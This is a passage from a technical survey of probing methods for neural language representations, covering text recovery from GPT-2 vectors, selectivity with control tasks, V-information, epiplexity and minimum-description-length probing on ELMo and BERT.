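| Up to 1,000 steps, 2,000 candidates | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| Up to 2,000 steps, 10,000 candidates | 97.5% | 27.5 |
| SipIt | 100% | 0.65 |

Every row uses the same network and kind of vector. SipIt shows that the vectors had not lost much of the text, though the 35% in the first row could suggest that they had if it were a probe's score. The errors were concentrated in the most common tokens, such as "the", "of" and the comma. GPT-2's vectors for these tokens lie close together, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong token.

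Both methods rely on having the vectors at all positions. The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze a language model and trained a second network, a decoder, to rebuild the text from the last vector, using up to about 96 hours on a 2017-generation graphics processor. For three pretrained models, including a Llama model with a billion parameters, the decoders recovered 35% to 40% of the tokens when the text was 16 tokens long, but only 5% to 6% at 512 tokens.

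Badger concludes that language model embeddings contain relatively little information about their input. This seems to contradict the theorem, but he acknowledges that practically any model is formally invertible on a finite dataset. He counts information as retained only if someone can find a way to recover it with reasonable effort, so he is measuring ease of extraction. His decoders work well enough when a network has learned to make its input readable. On small transformers with 512 tokens, they recovered 33.5% of the tokens from a network trained to reproduce its input, 5.0% from one trained to predict the next token, and 4.7% from an untrained one.

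### Later tokens, pooling and noise

Some representations contain less information than others. The clearest case is a left-to-right model's representation of an early word. In "love is blind", the vector for "love" can't contain anything about "is blind", because the model computes it without using those words. The vector is the same in every text that starts with "love", whether the word turns out to be a noun or a verb. BERT's vector for the same word can depend on the whole sentence. A comparison of probes on the two models at that position therefore includes a difference in information content.

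Pooling, which combines several vectors into one, can also lose information. If each word has a fixed vector, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average, and no probe can recover who bit whom from it. Averaging contextual vectors loses less information, since "dog" has a different vector in each sentence and the averages may differ too, but a single vector may still not retain everything in the original vectors.

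Noise destroys information when it means that different inputs can produce the same vector. Suppose a representation stores one fair bit and noise flips it one time in ten. The remaining uncertainty about the original bit is 0.47 bits, so the representation holds 0.53 bits of information about it. If noise moves each vector by less than half the smallest distance between any two original vectors, the input can still be recovered, because the nearest original vector is always the right one. SipIt tolerates errors in the vectors for the same reason.

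### Rounding and long inputs

Rounding also moves vectors, so the same rule about half the smallest distance applies. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the model had computed them. No two prompts in his sample collided at 8 bits per number, but at 4 bits, which leaves about 16 possible values for each number, he found 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues saw no collisions when they rounded a model's weights to 4 bits. This doesn't conflict with his result, because a model with rounded weights can still compute finely graded activations.

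Different long, repetitive prompts can produce final vectors that are indistinguishable at ordinary numerical precision. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared the final vectors for a sequence of ones and for the same sequence with an extra one at the end. They proved that these vectors grow arbitrarily close as the sequence gets longer, assuming that the effect of a token's position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference was close to the limit of machine precision at around 50 ones. The vectors converged more slowly when the digits varied, and in a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept them well apart. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) connects this convergence to a wider tendency of transformers to mix information across tokens too much as inputs grow longer.

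The injectivity theorem does not rule out two vectors becoming identical after rounding, because they can differ at every input length while the distance between them shrinks towards zero. The collision tests on sampled text were unlikely to include such pairs.

Nor does every collision cost information about the property. If two sentences share a vector but "love" is a noun in both, the vector still reveals the tag. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that an input shares its vector with another, and let the property have $k$ possible values. An input with a vector of its own loses nothing, and any other loses at most $\log_2 k$ bits on average, so

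$$I(T;S) - I(T;R) = I(T;S \mid R) \le \varepsilon \log_2 k$$

With 16 tags and one colliding input in a million, the loss is at most 0.000004 bits, which is too small for any probing experiment to detect.

### How much fits into one vector

Limited precision also limits how much information a vector can hold. A vector of 768 numbers with 16 bits each has $768 \times 16 = 12{,}288$ bits, so it can take at most $2^{12288}$ different values. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits if all tokens are equally likely. Twenty tokens then need about 312 bits, less than 3% of the vector's capacity. The vector can hold at most $12{,}288 / 15.6$, or about 787 tokens. Beyond that length there are more possible strings than vectors, so some strings must share a vector no matter what the weights are.

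Most of those strings are gibberish. Real text is far more predictable than random tokens, so it needs fewer bits per token, and a vector could in principle uniquely encode much longer passages of real text.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this capacity a language model can use. They froze the model and optimized a separate input vector for each text until the model reproduced the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens from a novel with at least 99% accuracy. For random words the limit was 792 tokens, because the model can't guess any of them and the vector has to supply them all. By the calculation above, one of this model's vectors, which has 4,096 numbers, could hold at most about 3,860 arbitrary tokens.

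These vectors come from a search, and a model reading the text normally would not compute them. But they show that capacity doesn't explain why Badger's decoders recovered so little from 512 tokens. A Llama model with a billion parameters uses vectors of 2,048 numbers, enough for 1,931 arbitrary tokens. Kuratov and colleagues found single vectors from which such a model reproduced 512 tokens. Badger's explanation is that predicting the next token usually requires only a few earlier tokens, so training doesn't reward a network for keeping the rest readable.

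### What is left for information content to measure

Information content is still useful as an upper limit on how well a probe can predict. A probe that beats the best possible prediction from the input suggests a mistake in the experiment. For example, a left-to-right model's representation of the first word in a sentence depends only on that word. If the first word were "love" and a probe on its representation could tell whether it was a noun or a verb better than the word alone allows, the labels would probably have leaked into the probe's training data.

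Measuring information content can also show whether information about a property survives a bottleneck, such as compressing a document into one short vector, rounding activations to 4 bits or adding noise to protect a user's privacy. Different designs can preserve different amounts of this information, and a powerful probe gives the tightest bound on how much remains.

But probing studies most often compare the layers of a transformer, and information content hardly differs between those. Two layers that both map different inputs to different vectors hold the same information at the same position. The theorem also holds at initialization, so training a transformer doesn't increase the information its final vectors hold about the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. This is right when the layer is lossless and the text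 so far determines the property, but it can be wrong when the property depends on later tokens or rounding has merged vectors. If probes score higher on one lossless layer than on another, the property is easier for them to learn from that layer.

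## The case for measuring what a limited reader can extract

Probes can score very differently on two transformer layers that hold the same information. Researchers who want to measure information content treat this difference as measurement error, but others think probes should measure it. They argue that every reader of a representation, whether a probe or a later layer of the same network, has limits, so what matters is how much a limited reader can extract.

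### The network's own last layer

Alain and Bengio arrived at linear probes by thinking about how information passes through an image classifier. The pixels contain at least as much information as any layer, since processing can't add information. But the network's final step only takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a softmax, and a weighted sum of pixels is a very poor way to recognize a lion.

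The network's final classification step has the same form as a linear probe. Training reduces its errors, which pushes the layer before it to represent the categories in a way that a linear classifier can separate. A linear probe on an earlier layer measures how separable the categories already are at that point.

Alain and Bengio tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 blocks of layers that chooses between 1,000 categories. The probe's error was 94% after the first block, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. Part of this improvement may come from the later probes having more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each feature over the whole image, which left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. The result for their digit-recognition network is easier to interpret because that network is small enough to probe without such shortcuts.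 After training, the error there also fell at almost every layer.

They decided against multilayer probes for the time being, because training one is not a convex problem.

The argument from the last layer works best for the property that the last layer predicts. ELMo is trained to predict words, and no part of it outputs part-of-speech tags, so a linear probe for tags needs another justification.

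### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang look for that justification in the probe's own contribution to the results. They compare a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. To measure the probe's contribution separately, they give it a task whose answers the representation can't already encode.

For parts of speech, they assign each distinct word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, drawing common tags more often so that the random labels have roughly the same frequencies as the real ones. Each word keeps its label in every sentence, so "love" might count as a number throughout the corpus, whether it is used as a noun or a verb. For grammatical dependencies, where the probe has to pick out another word in the sentence, they randomly assign each word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

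No network could have learned these labels from text, because they did not exist before the experiment. A probe can succeed only by recognizing each word from its vector and memorizing that word's label. For words missing from its training data, it has to guess. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. Hewitt and Liang want a probe to have high accuracy and high selectivity, because then memorization is less likely to explain its success.

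The table shows Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first contextual layer. They took selectivity into account when choosing the settings of the restricted probes. The default probes have no regularization, and the default multilayer probes have 1,000 hidden units.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | Linear, default | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
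| Part of speech | One hidden layer, default | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear, default | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | One hidden layer, default | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear, weight decay | 91.0% | 83.1% | 7.9 |
| Dependencies | One hidden layer, weight decay | 90.5% | 84.3% | 6.2 |

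For parts of speech, the default multilayer probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so nearly all of its extra capacity was useful only for memorizing. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced the number of weights from about a million to about 10,000 (for a representation of 1,000 numbers) but lowered accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points. The linear probe also memorized a lot, getting 71.2% of the random labels right.

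In the harder case of dependencies, the default multilayer probe did slightly better on random labels than on real ones, but it also beat the default bilinear probe by 3.3 points on the real labels. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe can't extract some of the information about sentence structure, so they accept that a researcher may sometimes prefer a multilayer probe. Selectivity on dependencies is not comparable with selectivity on part-of-speech tagging, because one of three rules is easier to memorize than one of 45 tags.

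Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity. It raised the bilinear probe's selectivity on dependencies to 16.7 but lowered the selectivity of both multilayer probes on parts of speech.

Selectivity helps explain why a probe can do almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. A linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy was nearly the same for ELMo's first layer and an untrained LSTM, but its selectivity was 26.0 for ELMo's first layer and 20.6 for the untrained LSTM. The difference arises because words are easier to recognize from the untrained network's vectors. Selectivity also ranks ELMo's two contextual layers in the opposite order from accuracy.

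### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task looks nothing like language, because its random labels never vary with context and so lack the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. The best possible "probe" for the task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the label a word had in the training data, or the most common label if the word is new.

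This is true, but Hewitt and Liang designed the task that way. If context could help with the random labels, the control score would mix memorization with whatever the network had learned about context. The objection does reveal a limit of control tasks, which is that they detect only one kind of work a probe can do, memorizing words. The probe in the exclusive-or example needs just two hidden units to compute the answer from $a$ and $b$. A probe that small could memorize very little, so it might well be selective and still do the whole computation itself.

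Pimentel and colleagues also question penalizing memorization, since people have to memorize words to know a language. But here the probe does the memorizing, and Zhu and Rudzicz insist on the difference between the probe learning a task and the original network learning it. A probe that has memorized the tags of 10,000 words shows only that the network's vectors distinguish those words.

Their last objection concerns errors. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the multilayer probe often labels "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the corpus treats it as singular. The linear probe makes this mistake less often. They suspect that the multilayer probe finds separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" in the vector and combines them into a category that the network may not represent. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the multilayer probe makes fewer errors overall,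 so it is less likely to mislead. For example, it was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment".

The overall difference is only 0.1 points, too small to settle much. Hewitt and Liang did not test their explanation of "Systems", but if it is right, a probe could also reach correct answers by combining features that the network keeps separate, so counting errors is not enough.

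### What selectivity estimates

Selectivity can't estimate information content. A reader with no limits would map every word to its random label, so it would score 100% on the control task. Its selectivity would therefore be zero or negative for every representation.

The same is true in bits. Let $C$ be the random label. If the vector identifies the word, it also determines $C$, so $H(C \mid R) = 0$ and the probe's cross-entropy on the control task is entirely its own error, $\mathrm{KL}_C$. Subtracting the cross-entropy on the real task gives

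$$H_{q_C}(C \mid R) - H_q(T \mid R) = \mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T - H(T \mid R)$$

The result can only be positive if the probe fits the random labels badly.

Zhu and Rudzicz derive an expression that differs from this one only by a constant. They wrongly treat random labels that are fixed for each word as independent of the representation, but this affects only the constant. They conclude from their expression that the errors of selectivity and of Pimentel and colleagues' gain are small if the probe fits both of its tasks about equally well. But a selective probe does not meet this condition, because it must fit the real labels much better than the random ones.

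In experiments with multilingual BERT, selectivity and the gain both generally favoured small probes, a little weight decay and at least 24,000 training steps. Beyond these rules of thumb, the two criteria don't agree much. Their rank correlations are low, so a researcher who picks a probe by selectivity will often pick a different one from a researcher who uses the gain.

### V-information

Selectivity corrects a probe's score for memorization, but it doesn't define how much a limited reader can extract. The V-information of Xu and colleagues does. It replaces the true conditional entropy with the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the probe family V can reach:

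$$H_V(T \mid R) = \inf_{q \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(T \mid R)\right]$$

The infimum is the lowest value that the family reaches or comes arbitrarily close to. $H_V(T)$ is the same quantity for members of V that receive no representation and always give the same probabilities. V-information is the difference:

$$I_V(R \to T) = H_V(T) - H_V(T \mid R)$$

Xu and colleagues require that if a member of V can output certain probabilities for some input, V must also contain a member that outputs those probabilities for every input. This allows a reader to ignore the representation, so seeing it can't make the reader's best predictions worse, and V-information is never negative. Linear probes with a constant term meet this requirement, because setting all the other weights to zero makes the output the same for every input.

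The link to mutual information follows from splitting the cross-entropy into the true conditional entropy and the probe's error. If the family can match the overall frequencies of the tags, then $H_V(T) = H(T)$ and

$$I_V(R \to T) = I(T;R) - \inf_{q \in V} \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

If V contains every function, it also contains the true probabilities $p$. The smallest error is then zero, and V-information equals mutual information.

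In the exclusive-or example, both representations have 1 bit of mutual information with $Y$. The smallest error of a linear probe is 1 bit for the pair $(a, b)$, so the pair has 0 bits of linear V-information. The smallest error is zero for the representation that stores $Y$ itself, so that representation has 1 bit.

Xu and colleagues include the family's smallest KL term in the quantity they measure instead of treating it as error. This lets researchers compare lossless layers, since two layers with equal mutual information can have different V-information.

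V-information is still in use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls it an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information" and describes it as useful because it puts many kinds of comparison on a common scale of bits. The paper also uses a version for single examples, which is negative when the model would have predicted better without the input.

### How computation can create usable information

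Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to show how V-information differs from mutual information. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could decrypt the messages, so they contain as much information about the sender's plans as the original text does. A reader that can only process ordinary language can extract almost none of it. Decrypting the messages raises the V-information for that reader from almost nothing to whatever it can learn from the plain text.

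In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) remark that Xu and colleagues never explicitly proved that V-information can violate the data-processing inequality. The exclusive-or example proves this for linear probes. Replacing $(a, b)$ with $Y$ is deterministic and adds no information, yet it raises the linear V-information from 0 to 1 bit.

The example also shows that V-information depends on direction. A linear probe extracts nothing about $Y$ from the pair $(a, b)$, but a linear probe given only $Y$ can narrow the four possible pairs down to two, which is 1 bit. Mutual information is 1 bit in both directions.

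Computation can raise V-information only up to the mutual information, which processing can't increase. Processing that the reader could have done itself doesn't raise V-information at all. Suppose a layer only multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $M$. A linear probe with weights $A$ on the output computes $A(Mh) = (AM)h$, which a linear probe on the input could compute with weights $AM$. So if linear V-information rises from one layer to the next at the same position, the network must have done something nonlinear or brought in information from other words.

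### Measuring it from a sample

Guarantees are easier to give for V-information than for mutual information because the probe only has to be the best in its family, even if it falls short of the true probabilities. Training can find the best linear probe.

What remains is the error from having a limited sample. Xu and colleagues prove that if the log-probabilities always lie between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ the estimate from $N$ independent examples is off by at most

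$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the family can fit random noise on $N$ examples. It usually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, as the second term does. For the 203,762 English training words in Pimentel and colleagues' study, the second term is about 0.12 bits at 95% confidence if no probability is below one in a thousand. Unlike the certified lower bounds on mutual information, this guarantee doesn't need a sample that grows exponentially with the amount of information. But the first term is larger for a more flexible family, so the guarantee weakens as V grows.

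Researchers who report the $R^2$ of a linear probe are already measuring what a limited reader can extract. If the property is a number and the probe is a linear regression with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, V-information equals $R^2$ times the variance of the property (in suitable units).

Negative gains also look different from this point of view. *Conditional probing* shows that subtracting a baseline's score from a representation's score, as Pimentel and colleagues did with fastText, estimates

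$$I_V(R \to T) - I_V(B \to T)$$

where $B$ is the baseline. Nothing prevents this difference from being negative. If V contains only linear probes, a negative value can simply mean that the tag is harder to extract linearly from BERT than from fastText. If the probe receives both vectors, the score instead estimates $H_V(T \mid B) - H_V(T \mid B, R)$, the usable information that the representation adds to the baseline. That quantity can't be negative, because the reader could always ignore $R$.

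V-information does not settle Hewitt and Liang's question about memorization. A linear probe on ELMo predicts 71.2% of the random labels, so the vectors have a lot of linear V-information about labels that did not exist when ELMo was trained. This measurement is correct because the vectors make individual words easy to recognize, but it doesn't mean that the network learned the labels.

### Charging the reader for what it has to learn

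Finzi and colleagues also object that V-information limits what a reader can compute but does not account for how hard that reader is to find. The best member of V may be one that only unlimited data or training could produce. Suppose a sender encrypts every message with the same secret key, and V contains all neural networks of some large size. One of these networks has the key built into its weights and decrypts every message. V-information would then count the messages as readable, even if no feasible training could find that network.

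Their alternative considers every program $P$ that predicts the data within a time limit, and adds the program's length in bits to the bits of surprise that remain. For predicting a set of labels $Y$ from representations $X$, the best program minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 P(Y \mid X)\right]$$

Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and it measures the structure a reader has to acquire. Time-bounded entropy is the remaining surprise, or what still looks random to that reader. V-information depends only on how much remains unpredictable, so it can't distinguish a reader that needs a short rule from one that needs a long rule if both rules are in V.

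In the exclusive-or example, suppose that a program which computes the exclusive-or is 20 bits longer than one which always answers "fifty-fifty". Guessing takes 1 bit per label, so the longer program is the better choice once there are more than 20 labels. The time-bounded entropy is then zero for the pair $(a, b)$, just as it is for $Y$ itself. The pair only requires a slightly longer program, and the extra length stays fixed as the number of labels grows. A linear reader, by contrast, can't use the pair however many examples it has.

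An experiment by Finzi and colleagues separates the same quantities, though it did not involve probes. They trained language models on cellular automata, in which a row of black and white cells changes step by step according to a fixed rule. Given a starting row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row 48 steps later. The starting row always determines the answer, so a reader with unlimited computation would predict it perfectly under every rule. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly, and time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was highest and epiplexity was close to zero. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they learned more of the structure, and epiplexity was high.

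The formal definition only partly solves the problem of readers that nobody can find. A decryption program with the key written into it is short and fast, so it would still be the best program for a large enough set of messages. The definition counts the length of the key, but not the search needed to find it. In practice, Finzi and colleagues can't search through all programs, so they train neural networks and count the training time towards the limit. This rules out readers that would take too long to train, but the result depends on how they measure a network's length. They use two methods, which usually rank datasets similarly, although one typically gives values several times higher than the other.

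## Measuring ease by code length, training data and probe complexity

V-information is defined for a fixed probe family and does not measure how hard it is to find the right probe within that family. Several proposals from 2020 and 2021 include this difficulty in the score. They allow a large probe and measure what it needs to predict well, using code length in bits, the number of labelled examples or some measure of the probe's complexity.

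The most widely used of these measures is code length, which comes from Voita and Titov (2020), *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. A representation's code length is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations.

### Sending the labels to Bob

Alice has the vectors for $n$ words and the tag of each word. Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. Without any probe, she can use a uniform code, which spends the same number of bits on each of the $K$ possible tags:

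$$L_{\text{unif}} = n \log_2 K$$

Voita and Titov used ELMo and 950,028 words from the Penn Treebank, labelled with 45 kinds of tag. Each tag takes 5.49 bits to encode, so the total is about 5,095 kbits (they count 1,024 bits to the kbit).

Alice can send a much shorter message if Bob has the same trained probe. They can then use a code in which a tag takes $-\log_2 q$ bits, where $q$ is the probability the probe gives it, so a tag with a probability of 0.99 takes only 0.014 bits. The length of the whole message is the probe's cross-entropy summed over the data.

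But Bob doesn't have the probe. If the code length didn't include it, Alice could train a huge probe that memorized every tag, and the message itself would be almost empty. The code length therefore has to account for the probe too, and there are two ways to do this.

### Paying for the weights

The direct way is to send the weights $\theta$ first and then the tags:

$$L(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

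Here $x_i$ is a representation, $y_i$ is its tag and $L(\theta)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the weights. The probe in this experiment has two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and about 2.07 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, Alice would need almost 13 times as many bits to send the probe as the uniform code needs for all the tags. Most of those bits would be unnecessary, since small changes to most weights hardly affect the predictions.

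The variational code pays only for the precision that matters. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a distribution $\alpha$ over the weights. Alice then finds a second distribution $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that need exact values and wide for the others, by minimizing

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}\right]$$

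The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode the tags. Suppose $\alpha$ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight that has to be 1, give or take 0.01, takes about 6.6 bits. If any typical value will do, $\beta$ can equal $\alpha$ for that weight, which then takes no bits. Voita and Titov chose an $\alpha$ that favours switching off whole units, so training also prunes the probe.

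The table gives their results for real tags and for the random labels of Hewitt and Liang's control task. The last column shows how many of the 1,024 inputs and of the 1,000 units in each of the two hidden layers remained after pruning.

| ELMo layer | Labels | Accuracy | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) | Pruned probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (word vectors) | Real | 93.7% | 163 | 173 | 406, 33, 49 |
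| 0 (word vectors) | Random | 96.3% | 267 | 302 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | Real | 97.5% | 85 | 96 | 664, 55, 35 |
| 1 | Random | 91.9% | 470 | 515 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2 | Real | 97.3% | 103 | 115 | 750, 75, 41 |
| 2 | Random | 89.4% | 612 | 717 | 815, 308, 481 |

On layer 1, the code for the real tags is 85 kbits long, or 0.09 bits per word, a sixtieth of the length of the uniform code. The code for the random labels is 470 kbits long, or 0.51 bits per word, which is 5.5 times as long as the code for the real tags, although the accuracies differ by less than six points. Much of the difference in code length comes from the probe, which keeps about 40,000 weights for the real tags and 307,000 for the random labels.

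On layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random labels than for the part-of-speech tags, but the random labels also have the longer code. Voita and Titov describe accuracy as wrong here, and it favours the random labels in 8 of the 10 probe settings they tried. It is wrong only as a measure of ease, though. The vectors do hold more complete information about the random labels, because a word's vector fully determines its random label but can't determine whether "love" is a noun in a given sentence. Code length also accounts for how hard the random labels are to memorize.

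No probe can avoid the bits needed to send random labels, because Bob can't know the labels in advance. If a text had 40,000 distinct words and each label had 4 bits of entropy, no code could average less than 160,000 bits (156 kbits). Selectivity, by contrast, falls to zero or below for a probe with no limits.

### Paying by training in public

The online code, also called the prequential code, never sends the probe. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, a random seed and a training procedure. Alice sends the first block of tags with the uniform code. Both then train the same probe on that block, Alice uses it to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If the blocks end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

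$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

Voita and Titov's first block contained 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the total, which required ten probes. Encoding the first 950 tags took 5.1 kbits, more than 5% of the final 96 kbits for layer 1. A probe that learns from few examples encodes the later blocks in fewer bits, so representations that make this possible have shorter online codes.

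The online code length now includes the probe's complexity through the probe's early mistakes. To recover that complexity, one can train a last probe on all the data and subtract its cross-entropy from the online code length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) does the same subtraction and treats the excess as the description length of the final predictor. This was only an intuition until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that the excess, or regret, of an online code is an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights. That length is relative to the training algorithm, so weights that the algorithm often reaches on the given inputs have short descriptions.

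The two codes agree closely in the table, although Blier and Ollivier had found in 2018 that variational codes compressed image labels far worse than online codes. Code length also varied less than accuracy when the random seed changed. With one seed, accuracy was higher for layer 1 (97.48%) than for layer 2 (97.31%), but with another it was lower (97.38% against 97.48%). The code lengths for the two layers stayed well apart.

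Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy whose layers above the word vectors were random. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, the first trained layer scored 97.8% and the first random one 95.7%. The online code was 192 kbits for the trained layer, 294 for the random one and 462 for the word vectors alone. They conclude that context helps the untrained network less than half as much as the trained one. This is true of the compression ratio (the uniform code divided by the actual code), which rises from 24.5 for the word vectors to 38.5 for the random layer and 58.8 for the trained one. In bits, however, the random layer saves 168 kbits over the word vectors and the trained one 270, so the untrained network achieves 62% of the trained network's saving. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code is shorter on the random second layer (54.3 kbits) than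 on ELMo's (56.8), although the online code is shorter for ELMo (55 kbits against 65).

### Choosing the probe by Bayesian evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, arrive at nearly the same quantity from Bayesian statistics. They treat a representation $R$ and a probe specification $P$ (an architecture with a prior over its weights) as a single model of the labels. Its evidence is the probability it gives to all the labels before seeing any of them, averaged over the prior:

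$$p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}, P) = \int p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta$$

For each representation they pick the $P$ with the highest evidence, and that maximum is the representation's score.

The two bits $a$ and $b$ from the exclusive-or example show how this penalizes both too little and too much capacity. There are 16 ways to label the four possible pairs yes or no, and a linear classifier can produce all of them except exclusive-or and its opposite. If a linear family has a uniform prior over those 14 labellings, its evidence is 1/14 for "both bits are 1" and 0 for exclusive-or. A larger family with a uniform prior over all 16 has evidence 1/16 for each. The evidence is therefore higher for the linear family on "both bits are 1" and for the larger family on exclusive-or.

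By the chain rule of probability,

$$-\log_2 p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}, P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{examples } 1 \text{ to } i-1, P)$$

The right-hand side is the online code of a fully Bayesian probe that updates after every example. The variational code is this length plus the divergence between $\beta$ and the true posterior distribution of the weights, so it can't be shorter. All three methods therefore estimate the same quantity when they use the same probe and prior, but Immer and colleagues choose the probe that best suits each representation.

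Immer and colleagues tested linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers on 28 tasks. On tasks about single words or pairs of words, the evidence seldom favoured a linear probe for a representation that held any information. Even a linear probe could be too complex. On German tags, a linear probe on BERT overfitted unless strong regularization pushed many of its weights towards zero. They conclude that the usual association between linear probes and ease of extraction is spurious.

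FastText had higher evidence than BERT for tense, and for every word-level task in Turkish, perhaps because it builds its vectors from pieces of words and Turkish words consist of many such pieces. BERT was better for dependency labels in all six languages. On two of the four sentence-level tasks, no representation did much better than random vectors, so the best probes may have just learned the most common answer.

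Immer and colleagues also report that random representations never beat trained ones, and say that this solves the puzzle of Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks. But their test was much easier, because they drew a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, and these vectors, unlike an untrained LSTM's, held no information.

### The cost of reaching a target

Both code length and evidence depend on how many labels the researcher has. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows why by plotting $L(n)$, the expected loss (the cross-entropy on new data) of a probe trained on $n$ examples. The usual score is the height of this curve at one $n$. With a flexible enough probe, the height at infinity is the conditional entropy, which gives the mutual information. The online code length is the area under the curve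 up to $n$. If two representations' curves cross, both the height and the area can be lower for one representation at small $n$ and for the other at large $n$.

Their example generalizes the exclusive-or. Each input is a string of $d$ random bits, and the label shows whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the string itself, and the other is the label with some noise. If $d$ is 100 and the noise flips one label in ten, a probe that reads the noisy label is right 90% of the time from the start, and its code uses 0.47 bits per label. A probe that reads the string and solves linear equations can only guess until it has seen about 100 examples, but after that it is always right. Its online code has a total length of 100 bits, however many labels follow, which is exactly the number needed to specify one of the $2^{100}$ subsets.

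Accuracy therefore favours the noisy label up to about 100 examples and the string after that. Code length switches later, at $100/0.47$, or about 213 examples, so the two measures disagree at 150 examples.

Whitney and colleagues propose to fix a target loss $\varepsilon$ in place of the number of examples. The $\varepsilon$ sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which the probe reaches the target:

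$$\min\{\, n : L(n) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The surplus description length adds up the loss above the target along the way:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max(0,\, L(i) - \varepsilon)$$

They computed all four measures for part-of-speech tagging on ELMo. Losses and lengths in the table are in nats, and the target is 0.1.

| ELMo layer | Loss, 461 examples | Code length, 461 examples | Loss, 474,838 examples | Code length, 474,838 examples | Surplus description length | Examples needed |
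| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.75 | 885 | 0.17 | 92,403 | over 40,882 | over 474,838 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1,009 | 0.08 | 52,649 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1,018 | 0.09 | 65,469 | 7,070 | 474,838 |

Code length ranks the word vectors first with 461 examples but last, by a wide margin, with the full dataset. Surplus description length avoids the early mistake. No layer has reached the target at 461 examples, so the method returns only lower bounds, a sign that more data is needed. The example counts in the last column are rough because each is the first tested size at which the loss was low enough.

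The researcher must still choose the target, and that choice can change the ranking. In the example with the hidden subset, a target of 0.5 bits favours the noisy label, which meets it immediately, while the string has a surplus of about 50 bits. With a target of 0.1 bits, the noisy label never meets it, and the string has a surplus of about 90 bits. The advantage of $\varepsilon$ is that it has a meaning outside the experiment. A researcher can take it from the requirements of an application, or train a large model on the raw input and use its loss, as Whitney and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. The result still depends on the training algorithm, since a linear probe would never learn the hidden subset from the string.

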